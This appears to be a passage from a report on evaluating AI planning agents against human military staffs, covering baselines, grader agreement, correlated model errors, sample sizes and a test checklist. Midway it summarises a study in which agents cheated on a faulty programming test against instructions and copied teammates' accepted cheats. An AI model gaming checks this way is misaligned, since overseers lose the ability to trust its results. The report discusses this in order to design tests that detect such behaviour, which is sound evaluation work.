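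No one knows whether 62 percent is better than a human staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues state that they have no human baseline because a planning team needs a week or more to write one such brief. The officers at the Fulda listed 22 percent of the experts' facts, but the two figures aren't comparable. Those officers had four hours for the whole problem and earned credit only for facts they wrote down, while a model in MA-Bench also earns credit for each listed mistake it avoids.

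The benchmark's one human measurement is of how often graders agree. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items from the models' briefs, and they split two against two on 26 of them (14 percent). Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. So even with a written key and yes-or-no questions, experts often disagree about whether a brief has a fault, which limits how precise an agent's score can be. Agreement was worst on the most serious wrong moves, partly because the wording of those items confused the graders.

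Some failures in the test have no obvious human counterpart. One model's content filter cut off every brief it wrote for one crisis and four of the five it wrote for another. The researchers scored the fragments as delivered, reasoning that a planning system that fails on two crises in ten has a reliability problem. This was the right choice, because a commander who receives half a brief has to find someone else to write it.

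### What nobody has tested

No published test has given a human staff and an agent the same mission and followed both from receipt to a finished order. The DASH sprints cover single decisions that take minutes, the staff college trials each cover one step, and the brigade at the Joint Readiness Training Center had no second staff working in parallel for comparison. No published comparison has had reviewers grade orders and count the defects without knowing who wrote them.

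The longest comparisons also ran for only a few hours at a stretch, so they can't show how a staff and an agent would compare after several days of fighting.

The Air Force says it wants people to choose among the software's options, but its published accuracy figures also leave out this arrangement, covering only people alone or software alone. Operators using the software should do better than the software alone if they reject bad options, but no better if they approve whatever ranks first. A test of this arrangement would need to record which of the software's faults the operators caught and how many times they replaced a sound option with a worse one.

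## Choosing the human standard and sizing the test

Anyone who gives a human staff and an agent the same missions has to decide which staff to use. A brigade staff on its fifth night, the best staff in the Army, and a staff that already works with the software would set three different baselines, and an agent could beat one and lose to the other two.

### Four staffs to compare with

| Staff | What the comparison tells the commander | Where it misleads |
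|---|---|---|
| A typical staff working to its real deadline | Whether handing over the work would make orders worse | Both may be too unreliable for the mission |
| A well-trained staff | Whether training would be a better buy than the agent | Few units get that much training |
| The best staff | How much room there is for improvement | Most commanders will never have that staff |
| A staff using the same tool | Whether taking people out of the work gains anything | A staff new to the tool will use it badly |

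To decide whether an agent should replace people, an evaluator should mainly compare it with the typical staff, because that is what the commander keeps if he turns the agent down. Staffs that volunteer will tend to be confident ones, so the evaluator should include every staff on the exercise schedule, even those that do badly.

A well-trained staff is a relevant standard when the commander could spend the same money on practice instead of an agent. The battalion groups that Thomas, Barber and Kaplan studied improved over only four one-day exercises. Suppose similar practice would cut a staff's failure rate from 64 percent to 45 percent. An agent that fails 50 percent of the time would beat the current staff, but practice would be a better use of the money.

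Researchers often compare AI with the best people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. This shows what people can do but overstates what a commander can expect, because a commander gets only one attempt. If a staff has a 36 percent chance of writing a sound plan, the better of two independent attempts is sound 59 percent of the time and the best of five 89 percent.

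Beating an unaided staff doesn't show that an agent should work alone, since the staff could use the agent too. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems build software agents for business tasks, let its human participants use an AI assistant that ran on the same model as the automated builder they competed with. The automated builder scored below the stronger of two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either person. This suggests that the people added something, though two people per task is weak evidence. The test also averaged only the builder's successful attempts, which inflates the score of a system that sometimes delivers nothing.

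In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research should test teams of people and machines far more than it does. They would keep tests of the AI alone as an inexpensive screen, use simulated users while designing the collaboration, and bring in real participants for systems close to deployment. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI did not make the best teammate, because people found it harder to predict. An evaluator with the budget for two comparisons should therefore compare the agent with a typical staff as it works now and with a similar staff that has learned to use the agent.

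### Equal conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That sample suits a measure of general ability, but a staff baseline needs people who hold the posts the agent would take over. The rule about tools also needs an exception. The typical staff should work with the tools it has now, including spreadsheets and digital maps, and only the staff in the second comparison should have the agent.

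The staff and the agent should have the same deadline, and the clock should run from the arrival of the mission until an officer approves the order. The agent's time then includes data preparation and the officer's review. The "under a minute" figure from the third DASH sprint left out data preparation. A generous deadline would let the staff perform better in the test than it does in the field.

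The human staff and the agent also need the same documents and someone to question. In *AppSci-Bench*, participants could question a simulated business user. In a staff test, an officer could play the division headquarters and answer questions from both sides. A good engineer who doubts a crossing rate of 30 vehicles an hour would call the division, and a test without that option would not show which planners ask.

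People who don't know the subject or have no reason to try will set a baseline that is too low. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they saw the task. A staff would similarly need time to learn the map, the units and any unfamiliar equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, has evaluators report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A report on a staff test should include the same details, along with how long the staff had worked together and how much its members had slept.

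Reviewers should write the marking key before anyone produces an order, and test it on a few old orders. Caban proposes that when a score decides whether a system goes into use, graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The planners who graded briefs for *MA-Bench* reached only 0.42 on a similar measure, so an evaluator should expect to rewrite or drop many items.

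### Whether matching the staff is enough

People disagree about whether the commander should accept an agent that fails just as often as the typical staff in the test but works much faster.

The argument for accepting it is that waiting for a better agent means more bad orders in the meantime. If staffs fail on 64 of every 100 orders and an agent fails on 50, a commander who waits for one that fails on 10 gets 14 extra bad orders per hundred until it arrives. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes the same complaint about cars in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, objecting that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the human record.

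Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still argue that an average failure rate doesn't capture all the harm. Their best argument is that an error in one model can appear in every headquarters that uses it. If ten division staffs each get a crossing rate wrong 10 percent of the time, they will make one such mistake on average, and so will ten copies of an agent with the same error rate. But if the staffs err independently, five or more will be wrong at once only about one time in 600, while ten copies that always err together will all be wrong one time in ten.

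Real models fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on questions with two possible answers. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means independent and 1 identical. The effective number of independent forecasters among N copies with correlation ρ is

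N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten copies were worth about 1.4. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten worth about 2.2.

Buying from several companies therefore helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

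Human staffs also share errors, because they attend the same schools, follow the same manuals and use the same databases, as the reviewers of the Minab target did. Nobody has measured how strongly their errors correlate. Divisions rarely face the same problem on the same night, whereas these studies gave every model the same questions. A developer can also correct a shared fault everywhere at once.

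The reply weakens the argument without removing it, and a rough calculation shows how much stricter the standard might need to be. Suppose that harm to a corps grows with the square of the number of divisions that issue a faulty order together, so two at once are four times as bad as one. With N divisions, an error rate p and a correlation ρ, the expected harm is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) + N²p²

Ten independent staffs with a 10 percent error rate have an expected harm of 1.9. Ten copies of an agent have the same expected harm at an error rate of 2.6 percent if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.7, or 5.9 percent if ρ is 0.2. On these assumptions, the agent's error rate has to be roughly a quarter to a half of the staffs'. The gap would be smaller if the staffs' errors were also correlated. There would be no case for requiring a lower rate if a faulty order in one division didn't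 make a faulty order in another more harmful.

Agents that read one another's work can also copy faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

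A staff equivalent would be a program that checks the format of orders and accepts one with no plan for a failed raft. Agents in other divisions might then assume the gap was approved. But the comparison is limited, because every task in the study was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and an honest planner can usually produce an acceptable order. The behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. People who think matching the staff is enough can fairly say that a buyer should test for copying and reject the models that do it. That requires testing agents in groups, since the same models mostly behaved well alone. Early warnings helped. When one teammate in the record had cheated and no check had accepted the cheat, a single warning from an honest agent cut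 the number of cheaters from 61 to 12 out of 80.

Opponents also worry that an agent's failures will be unfamiliar, so supervisors won't know where to look. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy had risen substantially over the two years, but reliability had improved only slightly. Most models handled tool failures well. Many did worse when an instruction was reworded, and the models had not become consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

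Their measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails on every night crossing would therefore score as perfectly consistent on them. That consistency is useful only if somebody knows where the agent fails. Its supervisors could learn not to use it at night, but until they did, every division using it would fail at night together. An agent that fails at random would spread its failures across divisions, but reviewers would not know which orders to check.

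Human staffs aren't consistent either, judging by how much the lifespan of their plans varied between divisions. Nobody has put a staff through the tests that Rabanser and colleagues used. Officers know from experience what a tired captain tends to forget. They could learn an agent's tendencies the same way, but they might have to start again when the model is updated.

An agent's speed is a weaker reason to hold it to a stricter standard. If it drafts the river-crossing order in ten minutes, the brigade staff still has almost all of its four hours for review. The staff has less time to recover from errors only if the commander uses the speed to issue more orders. Suppose 20 percent of drafts contain a defect, and an officer catches three quarters of them in a half-hour review but only a quarter in five minutes. Then 5 percent of orders go out defective after the longer review and 15 percent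 after the shorter one. The commander can deal with this by setting a minimum review time and judging the agent on the reviewed order.

Responsibility is harder to assign to an agent, because nobody can discipline or retrain it like an officer. Defenders of the equal standard reply that the commander signs the order either way, and that a log of the agent's sources is better evidence than a tired officer's memory. Opponents can answer that a signature means little if the commander had no time to understand the order. Both points are sound, but neither bears on the error rate, because an agent that makes half as many mistakes is no easier to hold responsible. They are reasons to require a named officer who has time to read the order and authority to stop it.

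The equal standard is therefore reasonable for ordinary defects when an officer reviews every order, but severe faults that could occur in several headquarters at once need a stricter one. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own.

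### How many plans the test needs

The number of plans each side must write depends mostly on how far apart the two failure rates are. If p₁ and p₂ are those rates, each side needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For failure rates of 64 and 50 percent, n is 7.85 × (0.2304 + 0.25) ÷ 0.0196, or about 190.

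| Staff's failure rate | Agent's failure rate | Plans needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 50% | about 190 |
| 64% | 40% | about 65 |
| 64% | 30% | about 30 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 5% | 2% | about 590 |

Showing that an agent is as good as a staff can take more plans than showing that it is better. No test can prove two rates equal, so the evaluator has to choose a margin and show that the agent isn't worse by more than that. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compared AI agents with experts at working out how compiled software functions, set the margin at one point on its marking scale. If a staff and an agent both have a true failure rate of 64 percent and the margin is ten percentage points, each side needs about 285 plans, even if the evaluator accepts a 5 percent risk of passing an agent that is ten points worse.

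The Army's exercises would take years to supply this many plans. Mower and colleagues report that it ran five Warfighter exercises in fiscal 2025. If each one yielded one complete division plan, collecting 30 plans would take six years and 190 would take 38. Fragmentary orders are more plentiful, at about ten per exercise or 50 a year. But orders from the same staff resemble one another, so the formula for copies of a model applies to them too. If the correlation between orders is 0.2, ten from one staff count as about 3.6 independent orders, and the year's 50 count as about 18. Reaching 190 independent orders would still take more than ten years.

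An evaluator needs fewer missions if the staff and the agent are given the same ones. Suppose that, of 100 missions, both fail on 44, only the staff fails on 20, only the agent fails on 6, and both succeed on 30. The staff's failure rate is then 64 percent and the agent's is 50 percent. The 74 missions on which both had the same result don't show which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 26, of which the agent succeeded on 20 and the staff on 6. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time. With this pattern of failures, a test needs about 100 shared missions, compared with 190 for each side if the sets were separate. Using the same missions helps much less if the staff and the agent find different missions hard.

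Past exercises can supply paired missions without new staff time. The evaluator picks a fragmentary order that a division issued, gives the agent every message the staff had received by then, and asks it to write the order. The agent must restart from the record for each order, because its first order would have changed the battle that followed. The record will lack phone calls and conversations, which puts the agent at a disadvantage. It may also contain reports that somebody corrected later, which would give the agent hindsight. Replays also can't show how well a staff would plan with the agent's help.

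Military schools can supply fresh groups. Lussier tested 106 groups of captains on his budget problem, far more than any exercise program could provide, although students are not a division staff. The choice of missions also matters. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human ratings of language models, test items that bring out differences in quality reduce the number of judgments needed. Missions with a planted contradiction, like the crossing-rate test suggested earlier, would probably separate good planners from bad ones quickly. These missions would overstate the failure rate on ordinary ones, so the evaluator should report their results separately.

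If graders misjudge 15 percent of orders at random, a true gap of 14 points looks like one of about 10, and the test needs about 400 plans per side instead of 190. Random mistakes affect both sides equally, but a grader who knows which orders came from software may favor one side. To hide the source, someone should put every order into the same template. At the end, the graders should guess who wrote each order, and if they are usually right, the blinding failed. *GDPval* (2025) compared AI and professional work in many occupations by having experts rank unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71 percent of the time. At that pace, two graders would need more than 200 hours between them to compare 100 pairs of orders.

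Using an AI model as the grader is cheaper but riskier. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge's scores showed a highly significant difference between groups but human ratings showed none. Officers should grade at least a random sample of the orders, and the evaluator should use their grades to correct the model's.

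### What the driving benchmark has

Driving has a human benchmark that planning lacks, because statisticians know roughly how many miles people drive and how many crashes they have. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used those numbers to assess Waymo's robotaxis. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the same miles would have produced about 203 crashes.

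Other companies reported their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for them. Similarly, an evaluator cannot calculate an error rate from training-center reports, because they list faults but do not count orders.

The two sides reported crashes differently, so counting miles was not enough. People leave about half of their crashes unreported, while the companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736. A test of staff work faces the same problem if the agent's log records every slip while observers write down only the staff errors that strike them as notable. Graders should apply the same threshold to the finished orders of both the agent and the staff.

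Driving conditions also vary. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own published comparison now covers 271.3 million miles and shows 82 percent fewer injury crashes. It adjusts the human rate to match the streets its cars use and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. The method uses what Waymo calls "4 simple counts", which are crashes and miles for its cars and for human drivers. For staff planning, the equivalents are defective orders and total orders for the agent and for the staff, on missions of similar difficulty.

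### A checklist, filled in for a fragmentary order

The left column lists what an evaluator should settle before the test begins. The right column gives those decisions for a division's fragmentary orders, such as one that moves a river crossing to the southern site after the enemy sinks several rafts.

| Settle in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision that the test informs | Whether the agent may draft fragmentary orders for an officer to review |
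| Comparison staff | One division staff from each of the ten most recent Warfighter exercises, none left out for doing badly |
| Second comparison | Student groups at the staff college writing some of the same orders with the agent's help |
| Missions | Ten orders from each staff, each replayed for the agent from the record up to the moment the staff began work |
| Clock | Runs from the event that prompted the order to an officer's approval, with the staff's deadline for both |
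| Information | The messages the staff had, and an officer who answers questions as the corps would |
| One opportunity to fail | One order |
| Failure | Any defect on the key: a missing boundary, a wrong place or time, a conflict with an order in force, an old report treated as current, or an order too late to carry out |
| Severe faults, counted separately | Troops or artillery fire sent to the wrong place |
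| Review | One officer reviews each of the agent's drafts in the time left; graders mark both the draft and the reviewed order |
| Graders | Two officers who did not attend the exercise and don't know who wrote each order; a third settles disagreements; agreement of at least 0.80 in a trial |
| Repeated runs | Five for each mission, then one more with the request reworded; only the first counts in the comparison |
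| Agents working together | Several agents share a file that contains a faulty order marked as approved |
| Size | 100 pairs, worth about 36 independent ones, because they come from ten staffs |
| Pass rule | The reviewed orders fail clearly less often than the staffs' orders, with no severe faults |

A test of this size would probably detect a fall in the failure rate from 64 percent to 30 percent, but not to 50 percent. It is also too small to show that the agent is within ten points of the staff, so the pass rule requires a clear improvement. Severe faults are rarer and harder to rule out. If a test finds none in n orders, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 100 orders, that is 3 percent, or about one severe fault a month for a division that issues one order a day.
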